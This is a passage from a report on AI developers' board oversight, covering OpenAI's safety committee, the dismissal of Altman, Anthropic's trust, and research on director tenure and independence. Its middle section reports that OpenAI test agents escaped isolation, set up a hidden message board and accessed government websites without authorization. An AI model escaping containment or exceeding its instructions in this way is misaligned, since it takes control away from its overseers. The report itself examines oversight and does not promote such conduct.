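In her best-known example, Toner says she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She had already said this in the 2024 podcast interview that *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) covered. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT began as a research project and that its underlying model had been available for more than eight months. If so, the launch may not have looked important enough to bring to the board, but a director could still expect to hear about a new product before the public did.

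A more serious allegation is that in late 2022 Altman told the board a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. IBTimes UK took this from social media posts by Ronan Farrow, one of the New Yorker reporters, so the account is several steps removed from the documents. The approval records could settle the matter.

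Musk's lawyer also contended at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits, testified that a board can't accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reported. But Schizer was assuming that the allegation was true, so his testimony isn't evidence for it.

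Even a lapse involving a fairly harmless model can matter to a board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes testimony by Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, about a model and the company's internal review panel, the Deployment Safety Board. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to have processes that people reliably followed before its technology became more powerful. McCauley similarly testified that she increasingly doubted whether OpenAI's board was meaningfully overseeing the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

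Altman disputes the directors' account. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was not trying to deceive the board, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. That verdict did not settle whether Altman or the directors were right.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal on behalf of OpenAI's new board and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors acted because of a breakdown in their relationship with Altman and a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

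Toner and the investigators agree that the directors had lost trust in Altman, but disagree over whether that made his removal necessary. Altman was already back as chief executive when the investigators finished their review. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the investigators weighed the evidence about safety information.

The dismissal was therefore mainly about who should make future safety decisions. In these accounts, the directors do not link their votes to a plan to delay or stop a particular model. The dismissal is strong evidence that such directors can act against management, but it doesn't show that they would hold back a release.

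### Why the dismissal lasted only five days

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman as chief executive, and no shareholder could reverse their decision or vote them out. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. The board couldn't make employees work for the chief executive it chose, and Altman was back within five days.

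Sutskever also changed sides and signed the employees' letter. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four directors, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still have outvoted him three to one. They gave way because they stood to lose the company. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever then left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

Insulation from shareholders affected what Toner was willing to risk. She said that even OpenAI's collapse could be consistent with the board's mission, and The Decoder reports that she was responding to what she called intimidation tactics by a company lawyer. A director who answered to shareholders could hardly have taken that position. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever defended his part in Altman's dismissal at the trial but said he had not wanted OpenAI to be destroyed.

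Sutskever also thought that his colleagues on the board lacked experience, had rushed the process and had accepted poor legal advice. The board named two interim chief executives within three days and never gave employees a detailed explanation. A better-prepared board might have kept more employees on its side. But many of them were about to have a chance to sell some of their stakes in the company at a high price, so they had reason to want Altman back whatever the directors told them.

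Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, had no seat or vote on its board but took part in discussions about who would replace the directors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates for the board if Altman returned. The Microsoft group vetoed at least two, and another candidate later joined the board. Nadella called the group's input suggestions. If OpenAI treated it as more than that, Microsoft had more influence over the new board than the directors who had legally controlled the old one.

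A director insulated from investors can still be vulnerable to colleagues, because a self-perpetuating board usually decides whether its own members stay. Investors could not have removed Toner, but she accused Altman of trying to push her off the board by lying to other directors, as Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reported.

### The models that Zico Kolter's committee delayed

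For some time, outsiders could not tell whether the SSC had ever used its powers. In November 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential.

Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." Not For Private Gain quotes this passage from the transcript. He said that many other times the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting from the courtroom, also recorded the two formal requests.

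Kolter's testimony is better evidence than exists for most claims about boards and AI safety, because he was under oath and describing events he had taken part in. But he had an interest in showing that his committee was effective, and the reporters' account confirms only that he said this. His phrase "sort of formally" leaves unclear whether the committee passed a resolution or Kolter just asked managers to wait.

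Kolter's three colleagues on the committee at the time apparently also sat on the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC). If the committee decided the two requests by simple majority, at least two of those three must have supported each delay. The delays would then show that directors who help run the business, and not just the committee's independent chair, will sometimes hold up a model.

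Management might have waited anyway. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accepted the committee's authority, or that they already agreed the model wasn't ready. The requests for information are in one way better evidence of influence, because managers who submit a model for final review presumably think they have supplied enough data. If the committee asks for more, it probably caused the resulting delay.

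Kolter's published testimony doesn't specify which models were delayed, for how long or why, or whether the formal requests came before or after the October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general. A two-day delay to finish a report would matter much less than a two-month delay to fix a dangerous fault. The number of models the committee reviewed also matters, because two formal delays in five reviews would suggest an active committee, while two in fifty would suggest that it rarely objected.

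Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority. Without that disclosure, a researcher could compare planned launch dates with actual ones and look for late changes to safeguards. That might identify the delayed models, though software faults or a shortage of computing power can also delay launches.

### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

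A researcher judging the SSC's part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face needs to know when the committee first heard that OpenAI's agents were escaping their test environment. According to Not For Private Gain, agents that were supposed to be isolated had been using an improvised message board since May 12. Staff noticed it that month but did not understand its significance. The committee might have heard about it then, after one of the later warnings, or only once Hugging Face disclosed the attack in mid-July.

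OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee the company's investigation, but the committee's role before the attack is unknown. If managers never told the committee about the warnings, its failure to stop the tests is weak evidence about its members' willingness to act. If the committee knew about them and let the tests continue, that would be evidence against the claim that independent members make a developer more cautious.

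OpenAI then made several decisions to slow down. In August, it paused some training and testing because its model Astra was approaching a critical level of cyber capability, and on August 28 it restarted its largest training run. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, designated Astra as the company's first model to reach that level. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. On September 28, it announced it would hold back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

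OpenAI's public explanations credited staff and executives. Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* attributes the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) likewise presents the delay as OpenAI's choice. Two months later, an essay credited to Altman, Brockman and OpenAI cited the September pause as a safety decision that had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

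The SSC may have ordered a pause, ratified one that management had proposed, or only been told about one. Because its proceedings are confidential, OpenAI might announce a pause without mentioning the committee in any of these cases. Minutes would help to show which happened, since a resolution dated before management's decision would suggest that the committee initiated the pause, and a later one would suggest that it ratified a decision already made.

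The timing of Christiano's appointment is also weak evidence of influence. He joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on September 9, and OpenAI announced 19 days later that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. An AI safety researcher might well have argued for the delay. But the company had other reasons to be careful, including the attack on Hugging Face and the government websites its agents had accessed. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners, suggests that the appointment was a public relations move during the uproar. His appointment and the delay may both have been responses to the same events.

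Outsiders would learn more about the committee's influence from a decision to resume training than from the decision to pause. Executives had strong reasons to pause after a public embarrassment. Once the embarrassment fades, they will have commercial reasons to resume, so a committee that made them wait longer would be imposing a delay they might not have chosen themselves.

### Documents that could show what the committee knew

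On August 4, state authorities told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the oversight of its model tests, along with any complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) warned of court sanctions if the company didn't. That demand should cover any papers the SSC received about the tests, though preserving them doesn't make them public.

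California sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

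Naming the Foundation as a defendant does not establish what its committee knew. But if the case proceeds, the state could ask for the SSC's agendas and minutes from May to September, which would be much better evidence than either side's statements to the press.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, also wrote to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the SSC and two other bodies, they warned that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Their letter gave the committee a warning that hadn't passed through management. If the SSC opened an inquiry or OpenAI changed its rules for staff, that would be a sign that the committee had acted on the letter.

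OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require an annual report on its progress toward its mission, and the first one should have been another source. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the report was due about a year later. Not For Private Gain found no report in September 2026, and there has been no clear sign of one since. Even if published on time, the report might reveal little about the SSC, because it only has to show progress toward the mission, not list the committee's decisions.

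### Anthropic's trust, its safety policy and Mythos

Anthropic's board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before the February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the trustees should have had a chance to object. To show that they influenced the rewrite, a researcher would need an earlier draft, or a trustee's or director's account of what the trust asked for and what Anthropic changed in response.

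The directors chosen by the trust could not have controlled the result by themselves. In February they held at most three of the board's six seats, and if the later tie-breaking rule already applied, Dario Amodei could have passed the new policy on a three–three vote. They may also have supported the policy.

Without records of those discussions, the trustees' silence doesn't show whether they had influence. Trustees who liked the new policy had no reason to criticize it. Those who disliked it might have won changes privately, lost the argument and kept quiet, or avoided a fight they expected to lose. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders supports them.

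Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model gives slightly better evidence, although the account comes from someone outside the company. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos after tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards, to the public. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay the release of Mythos.

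Gadinis is a named expert, but NPR doesn't report that he had seen board papers or spoken to the trustees. His account also makes it hard to isolate the trust's influence. If the founders already wanted to restrict Mythos, they might have done so without a trust. The trustees may have made that choice easier by reassuring the founders that the board would support them. Gadinis added that Anthropic thought it was leading its competitors at the time, which would have given it less to lose by waiting.

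Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, described a more revealing situation to NPR, in which the trust wants several more months of safety tests on an advanced model but the founders think it is ready. The founders could then ally with employees to neutralize the trust's control rights. If Anthropic ran the tests despite the founders' objections, that would be strong evidence of the trust's influence, which is much harder to see when everyone agrees on a delay.

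### Appointed directors and long-serving directors

Directors with long connections to OpenAI were on both sides of the vote to dismiss Altman. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had been with the organization since its founding in 2015, and Sutskever opposed the other two. D'Angelo and McCauley, who had served on the board for about five years, voted the same way as Toner, who had served for about two.

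Directors' support for the dismissal was more closely related to their jobs than to their length of service. All three outside directors supported it, compared with one of the three executives. That fits the argument that people who don't work for a chief executive are freer to act against them, but six people and a single vote are far too few for a statistical test.

The evidence of delayed releases comes from the SSC, whose chair, Kolter, had been a director for less than two years when he testified. D'Angelo, a director since 2018, is also on the committee, but its votes are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether he supported the delays. *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes him for owning a stake in Cerebras, a chip company that has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. A new director with the same stake would have the same possible conflict of interest.

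Anthropic's trust chose its first director in 2024, so none of its choices has served long. The public evidence on appointed and self-selected members therefore comes mostly from people in their first few years on a board. It gives some support to the idea that such members can delay a model or act against a chief executive, but it can't show how they would behave after 15 or 20 years, when they might know the company better but also have closer ties to the people who run it.

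## What term limits have changed on other boards

Research on ordinary companies suggests that boards improve as their members gain experience and then get worse, with the turning point at an average tenure of about ten years. A director's dependence on the chief executive may matter more than length of service. But most of these studies measured share prices, profits and pay, and none tested whether a board held back a dangerous product.

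### How long service could help or harm

A director who has served for many years knows which of management's forecasts turned out wrong and why earlier plans failed, and may also find it easier to challenge a chief executive who arrived later. At an AI developer, for example, a long-serving director might remember that managers cut safety tests short before an earlier launch, and ask about testing before the next one.

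Long service can also make a director less useful. Directors and executives who have worked together for years may become friends. What a director learned about the technology when they joined may be out of date. A director who approved a safety policy may be slow to admit that it has failed.

*Length of Board Tenure and Outside Director Independence* (Vafeas, 2003) tested whether long service is mainly a sign of expertise or of friendliness to management. Directors with 20 or more years on a board were almost twice as likely as others to work in a profession with ties to management, and more likely to sit on the committees that nominate directors and set executives' pay. Chief executives tended to earn more when these directors sat on the pay committee, especially if the chief executive was already powerful.

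Vafeas concluded that directors need term limits, but the results don't show that long service made directors friendlier to management. A lawyer or banker who does business with management may have been friendly from the start and stayed for 20 years for that reason. If so, a rule against business ties would address the problem more directly than a term limit.

### Why an average of ten years does not support a ten-year limit

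*Zombie board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) provides the most detailed evidence on tenure. It covers 2,222 large and mid-sized US companies between 1998 and 2010, and compares the average tenure of each company's outside directors with its Tobin's Q, a common measure of value that divides a company's market value by the value of its assets.

Companies' value rose with their directors' average tenure up to about ten years and then fell. The effect was small. An increase from five to seven years was associated with a rise in Tobin's Q from 1.697 to 1.720, or a little over 1%. A decrease from 13 years to 11 was associated with a rise about half as large. The quality of boards' decisions on acquisitions, financial reporting and executive pay followed the same pattern.

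If directors join at regular intervals and all leave after ten years, their average tenure at any time is about five years. An average of ten years would require a limit of about 20. On Huang and Hilary's figures, a strict nine-year limit could therefore keep a board well short of its most valuable level of experience.

The harm from long or short tenure also depended on the company. Long tenure did more harm where the chief executive was powerful, for instance as a founder or board chair. Companies that outsiders found hard to assess, as shown by few or inaccurate forecasts from analysts, suffered more from short tenure. An AI developer run by its founders could have both problems, since its new directors have a lot to learn and its long-serving ones may be reluctant to oppose the founders.

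A higher company value doesn't necessarily mean better safety oversight, because a company that releases a risky model early may be worth more until something goes wrong. Huang and Hilary's results on financial reporting are more relevant, because accurate reporting, like safety, depends partly on directors questioning what managers tell them. The results suggest that experience can improve oversight up to a point, but directors who can spot doubtful accounts may still miss a flaw in a safety test.

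### Successful companies keep their directors

Simple comparisons of tenure and performance can mislead because performance also affects tenure. Shareholders have little reason to replace the directors of a successful company, and the directors have little reason to leave, so long service may look as if it caused the success. But Huang and Hilary point out that a struggling company may find it hard to attract new directors, so the old ones stay and long service looks harmful.

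In 2026, Alphabet's independent directors had served for an average of 15 years, and Meta's outside directors for about five. Both averages were well outside the 8-to-11-year range in which Huang and Hilary found the highest company values, yet both companies are among the most valuable in the world. These averages can't show whether either company would have done better with a different board.

Controlling for a company's other characteristics only partly solves this problem. Huang and Hilary also looked at 151 sudden deaths of outside directors, because a death changes a board's average tenure without anyone choosing it. The company's shares rose by about 1% more than expected over three days when a death moved the average closer to ten years, and fell by about 1.4% when it moved the average further away.

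Investors' reactions to the deaths make it more likely that tenure affects a company's value, but they show only what investors expected over a few days. If a board's average tenure is 15 years, a death that lowers the average probably removed one of its longest-serving directors, so the reaction may partly reflect investors' opinion of that director. Unlike a death, a term limit would let the company know the departure date years ahead and prepare a successor.

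### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Two directors who have each served for ten years can have very different relationships with their chief executives. One may have helped to choose a chief executive who took office three years ago. If the other director's chief executive has been in office for 20 years, he or she probably had a say in that director's appointment.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) uses this difference to separate dependence on the chief executive from length of service. It defines directors as "co-opted" if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. At US companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1996 to 2010, on average, 69% of directors were independent in the usual sense, but 47% were co-opted.

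They then compared each company with itself in other years. When the co-opted share of the board was higher by one standard deviation, or about three directors on a board of ten:

- the link between poor share performance and the chief executive's dismissal was about two-thirds weaker
- the chief executive's pay was about 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year
- spending on buildings, equipment and other physical assets was about 3% higher

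Dismissals depended on whether the independent directors had joined the board before the chief executive, while the share of independent directors explained little of the variation. The dismissal result is the most relevant to AI safety, but Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, which must include some who left by choice. The spending result disappeared when they compared companies with others in the same industry.

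Longer-serving chief executives tend to have more co-opted directors, and may for other reasons be harder to dismiss. Coles and colleagues therefore also removed the part of co-option that the chief executive's tenure explained, and found broadly similar results. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2017) found a similar pattern over a much longer period, from 1918 to 2011. Boards became more independent in the year a new chief executive arrived, then less independent with each year the chief executive stayed.

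Applying this measure to AI developers changes how Alphabet and Meta compare. Only a few of Alphabet's ten directors joined in or after 2019, the year Sundar Pichai became its chief executive. All eleven of Meta's directors other than Mark Zuckerberg joined after he took charge. Meta's board therefore looks much more dependent on its chief executive than Alphabet's, though the measure ignores the voting power of Alphabet's founders.

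The measure works less well at Anthropic, where it would count every director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust as co-opted, because Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began. If the trustees choose directors without his help, there is little reason to expect them to be loyal to him. The measure may work better for the seventh seat, because that director needs the consent of a committee that includes Amodei's sister Daniela.

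### How a term limit can make a board more dependent

When a director who joined before the chief executive reaches a term limit, the replacement is co-opted, meaning appointed after the chief executive took office. Once a chief executive has served longer than the limit, every other director subject to it is co-opted. Adam D'Angelo is the only current outside director of OpenAI who joined before Sam Altman became chief executive in 2019, and a ten-year limit would remove him in 2028.

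From 2002, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq required a majority of each listed company's directors to be independent. Companies that fell short mostly added new directors. This made their boards formally more independent, but had the side effect of increasing co-option, because the new directors all joined under the sitting chief executive. Coles and colleagues used the rule change to test whether co-option itself weakened oversight, and got results largely consistent with their earlier ones.

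*Not clawing the hand that feeds you* found that co-opted boards were less likely to adopt clawbacks, which let a company take back an executive's pay, particularly when the company was likely to need them. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) links co-option to takeover defences. Neither study looked at safety, but a safety policy restrains executives, as clawbacks do, so a co-opted board might be slower to adopt a strict one.

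Co-option may also have benefits. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found that co-option encouraged innovation, because managers had less reason to fear losing their jobs if a risky project failed. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, describes findings of both benefits and harms.

### National limits on independent directors

Researchers can test the effects of term limits better when a government or stock exchange imposes them than when companies choose their own. Companies that adopt a limit voluntarily may already be well run, or may be trying to remove a particular director. When every company has to follow the rule, researchers can compare those that had directors over the limit with those that didn't, before and after the change.

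The rules differ in what happens when a director reaches the limit.

| Place | Limit for independent directors | What happens at the limit | Can the company keep the director as independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nine years | The director's independence is in doubt | Yes, if the board explains why |
| India | Two consecutive terms of up to five years each | The director must leave for at least three years | No |
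| Singapore | Nine years | The director stops counting as independent | No |
| Hong Kong | Nine years, phased in from 2028 | The director stops counting as independent | No, once the rule fully applies |

Britain's rule is part of a corporate governance code that works by "comply or explain". A board can tell shareholders that a director who has served 12 years still thinks independently, and they can decide whether to believe it. This lets a board keep a director whose knowledge is hard to replace, but leaves the decision to colleagues who may want the director to stay. Huang and Hilary noted that most countries with a guideline had chosen this flexible approach, usually with a limit of nine to 12 years.

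India went further in its Companies Act of 2013. A second term needs a special resolution of the shareholders, which takes three-quarters of the votes cast. After two terms, a director can't return to the board or work for the company in another role for three years. Service before April 2014 did not count, so the first directors reached the ten-year limit in 2024.

Singapore used to let a long-serving director still count as independent if shareholders approved in two votes, one of all shareholders and another that excluded directors, the chief executive and their associates, so that insiders could not approve their own choice. The exchange announced in January 2023 that it would end this exception, and the nine-year limit took full effect at annual meetings in 2024. Hong Kong had also let shareholders vote to keep a director past nine years. At a company like Meta, where one person controls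 most of the votes, that person would decide such a vote unless he was excluded from it.

Directors in Singapore and Hong Kong can stay on the board after nine years, losing only the label "independent" and any committee seat that requires it. A director who influenced safety decisions through friendship with the chief executive could therefore keep doing so. India's rule cuts more of a director's ties to the company, but it doesn't stop a former director from giving private advice.

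We have no well-established estimate of how these limits have affected boards' decisions. India's and Singapore's limits first took full effect in 2024, and Hong Kong's has yet to do so, so there has been little time to observe the results. Companies could also replace directors before the deadline, so a study that began in 2024 would miss part of the effect. British companies have had longer to adjust, but they can depart from the rule if they explain why, so those that follow it may differ in other ways from those that don't.

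Even a good study of term limits would probably begin with share prices and profits, which companies publish. It could show whether replacing experienced directors costs shareholders money. To learn about safety, researchers would need to know whether the new directors delayed products, asked for more tests or dismissed executives more often. Industries with public records of recalls and inspections, such as drugs and food, might offer better evidence than AI.

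### Staggered boards and company value

Staggered boards make directors harder to remove, but they don't keep any director on longer than shareholders will accept. When directors are split into three groups, a challenger must usually win elections in two successive years to get a majority. Critics argue that this protects poor managers, while defenders argue that it lets good ones finish long projects. The number of S&P 500 companies with staggered boards fell from 300 in 2000 to 54 in 2020.

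*The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, NBER, 2005) found that US companies with staggered boards were worth less than others. A 2003 draft put the difference at about 6% of market value for the median company. The difference appeared where the company's charter created the staggered board, but not where the bylaws did. Shareholders can usually change bylaws by themselves, whereas a charter amendment has to start with the board. According to the paper, both kinds of board offer continuity, but only the charter version protects directors from determined shareholders, so that protection is the more likely cause of the lower value.

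The comparison can't rule out that weak companies were more likely to adopt staggered boards. Bebchuk and Cohen found that having a staggered board in 1990 predicted lower value between 1995 and 2002, even after accounting for a company's value in 1990, but they called their evidence on cause and effect "suggestive".

Cremers, Litov and Sepe followed companies over time and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their 2014 draft, *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited*, confirmed that companies with staggered boards had lower values than other companies. But a company's value rose by about 3.7% when it adopted a staggered board, and fell by a similar amount when it gave one up. Low value also helped to predict which companies would adopt one. That could explain the conflict, since a company that started with a low value would still have a lower value than others after improving. In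 a 2016 summary of the final version, *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), two of the three report the same direction of effect with data from 1978 to 2015.

Following companies over time also has a weakness, because many of the changes in the data came from large companies that gave up their staggered boards in the 2000s. Critics replied that large companies were already losing value then, so the loss may have had nothing to do with their boards.

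Because companies choose whether to have staggered boards, *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?* (Cohen and Wang, 2013) used two Delaware court rulings from 2010 to isolate the boards' effect. The first ruling weakened staggered boards at some companies, and the second reversed it within weeks. Share price movements suggested that investors thought staggered boards reduced value. *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value* (Cohen and Wang, 2017) defended that result and found the effect mainly in companies worth more than about $1 billion. The rulings came too close together to show any long-term effect.

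### The Massachusetts law of 1990

In March 1990, the British company BTR tried to buy Norton, a Massachusetts maker of sandpaper and ceramics, against its board's wishes. Norton's managers asked the state legislature for help, and within weeks it passed a law that gave every company incorporated in Massachusetts a staggered board. Norton then agreed to a higher offer from a French company, but the law stayed in force for the other companies, most of which had no part in the dispute.

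Daines, Li and Wang (2021), in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*, studied 57 of the companies that had no staggered board before they came under the law. They matched each with two similar companies from other states and followed them all from 1984 to 1997. In the seven years after the law, the Massachusetts companies' Tobin's Q rose by an average of 14.3% relative to the others. The Massachusetts companies also spent more on research and equipment, and obtained more and better patents.

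The gains came mainly from young companies and those that spent heavily on research, especially those that Wall Street analysts followed closely. In a broader set of large US companies, Daines and colleagues found that staggered boards were associated with higher value at young companies that outsiders found hard to assess, but with lower value at mature ones. An average across all companies would hide both effects. This difference between young and mature companies would explain much of the disagreement, because Bebchuk and Cohen's data covered mostly large, established companies.

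The conflict is not fully settled. Cremers, Litov and Sepe also studied the Massachusetts law and found higher values among the state's companies on average, but not among those the law newly affected, where an effect should have appeared. The sample used by Daines and colleagues included only 57 such companies, half of them in information technology. Boards could opt out of the law, and 16 did, though they could opt back in at any time.

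Anthropic plans to have a staggered board once most of its founders have left. It resembles both kinds of company. It is young and its research is hard for investors to judge, but it is worth far more than the small companies in the Massachusetts study. Staggered boards affect a company's value largely by making hostile takeovers harder, which a trust that elects a majority of directors already does.

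The Massachusetts results support one part of the case for insulating directors, since companies that were better protected from impatient investors invested more in long-term work. They don't show that directors used that freedom to be careful. At an AI developer, long-term investment could mean more safety research or a larger training run and a more dangerous model.

### Ending life membership at the International Olympic Committee

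The International Olympic Committee (IOC), which chooses where the Olympic Games take place, is also a self-perpetuating body, because its members elect new members. For about its first 70 years, members could serve for life. Those who joined from 1966 onwards had to retire at a fixed age, first 72 and later 80, but most did not have to seek re-election before then.

The IOC made larger changes after a scandal. In late 1998, it emerged that the organizers of Salt Lake City's winning bid for the 2002 Winter Games had given money and gifts to IOC members and their families. Ten members resigned or were expelled. In December 1999, the IOC introduced eight-year terms, renewable by re-election, and lowered the retirement age to 70 for new members. It limited future presidents to one term of eight years and a second of four.

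Under the new rules, existing members kept the older age limit, and those elected before 1966 could still serve for life. João Havelange of Brazil joined in 1963 and stayed for 48 years. He resigned in 2011, at 95, as the IOC's ethics commission was preparing to report on payments he had received from a marketing company. A term limit that exempts sitting members can therefore take decades to affect the people whose conduct prompted it.

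The IOC also kept the power to relax its own rules. In 2014, it allowed up to five members at a time to stay as long as four years past the age of 70. Members could renew their eight-year terms any number of times until they reached the age limit, and their colleagues voted on each renewal. In company-board terms, the reform turned lifetime seats into open-ended ones with an age limit.

No well-known study has measured how the new terms affected the IOC's decisions. Doing so would be hard because the same reform also banned members from visiting cities that were bidding for the Games, set up new ethics rules and reserved seats for athletes elected by other athletes. If later votes were more honest, any of these changes could be the reason. The shorter terms evidently did not end suspicions of vote-buying, since Brazilian and French prosecutors have investigated alleged bribes behind the 2009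 decision to give Rio de Janeiro the 2016 Games. The visiting ban targeted bribery more directly than term limits did, because it removed an opportunity for every member, however long they had served.

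## What removing votes or changing the appointer has done on other boards

A company that wants to weaken one of its board members can take away the member's vote, abolish the seat, or change who appoints the member. If Costa, the trust-appointed director on the invented AI company's board, lost only the vote, Costa would still read the papers and argue at meetings, as Zico Kolter can on the board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC). Without the seat, Costa would hear about most decisions after the board had made them. If shareholders filled the seat instead of the trust, the board would have as many votes as before, but Costa's successor would have to please shareholders to keep the seat.

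Reforms often remove votes and change the appointer at the same time, so it can be hard to tell which change had an effect. The best measurements come from German companies and US pension funds, and they concern investment, not safety.

### Taking a vote from bankers at the Federal Reserve

Each of the US Federal Reserve's 12 regional Reserve Banks has nine directors. Commercial banks that belong to the system elect three Class A directors to represent them and three Class B directors to represent the public. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington appoints three Class C directors, who also represent the public.

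Until 2010, all nine directors chose the Reserve Bank's president, subject to the governors' approval. The president oversees the staff who supervise many of the region's banks, so bankers helped choose the head of their own supervisor. This attracted little public attention until the financial crisis, when the Reserve Banks made more than a trillion dollars of emergency loans. The chief executives of JP Morgan Chase and Lehman Brothers sat on the New York Reserve Bank's board while their companies took part in emergency programs.

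Section 1107 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 took away the Class A directors' vote on a Federal Reserve Bank's president but left them on the board. Member banks had elected six of the nine directors who chose the president. They now elect three of the six who do, so the directors they elect hold half of the votes instead of a majority.

The act also required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to review the Reserve Banks' boards. GAO's *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011) identified at least 18 current and former directors with ties to institutions that had used an emergency program, 15 of them Class A directors. After reading board minutes and interviewing directors, the auditors found no evidence that the boards had helped authorize the programs or approve borrowers. They also found no systematic favoritism in the lending. The New York Reserve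 Bank's staff consulted some directors while designing the programs, but in their roles as heads of large companies, not as board members.

The Dodd-Frank Act took a vote from all Class A directors, whatever their individual interests, but not from Class C directors, who are appointed to represent the public. It therefore would not have affected the director in one of the most awkward conflicts in GAO's review. He was a Class C director and chairman of the New York board, and he also owned shares in Goldman Sachs and sat on its board. When Goldman became a bank holding company in September 2008, Federal Reserve policy made him ineligible for his seat. The New York Reserve Bank requested a waiver, and while the Federal Reserve's governors considered it, he acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan. The governors didn't know about the purchases when they approved the waiver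 in January 2009. He resigned that May.

Class A directors have also kept some indirect influence over the choice of president. They can't join the search committee, take part in the board's deliberations about candidates or vote on reappointing a president, but they can give the committee their opinion of a candidate, as bankers outside the system can. According to *The Board Can Strengthen Its Processes for Selecting Certain Federal Reserve Bank* (2026), a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, nine of the 12 Reserve Banks let Class A directors help to recruit or approve nominees for the Class C seats. Class C directors vote on the president, so sixteen years after bankers lost that vote, most Reserve Banks were giving them a say in choosing some of the people who had it. The governors' staff plans to propose a policy change by mid-2027.

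### Did the lost vote change anything?

No study appears to have measured whether the reform changed who became president or how strictly the Reserve Banks supervised their members. The available evidence describes presidents' careers. *Insider Interest, Not Industry Influence* (Hayes, 2019) found that only two of the 12 presidents then in office were veterans of the financial industry, while nearly all the others had worked for the Federal Reserve. Most of the previous generation were also Federal Reserve insiders, and nearly all of them got the job while Class A directors could still vote, so the pattern is not good evidence that the reform changed who was chosen.

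Perhaps the bankers had never used their votes to choose a fellow banker, or perhaps the governors' power to approve the choice mattered more than those votes. A president's career is also a crude measure of the bankers' influence, since someone who has never worked at a commercial bank may still be lenient with banks.

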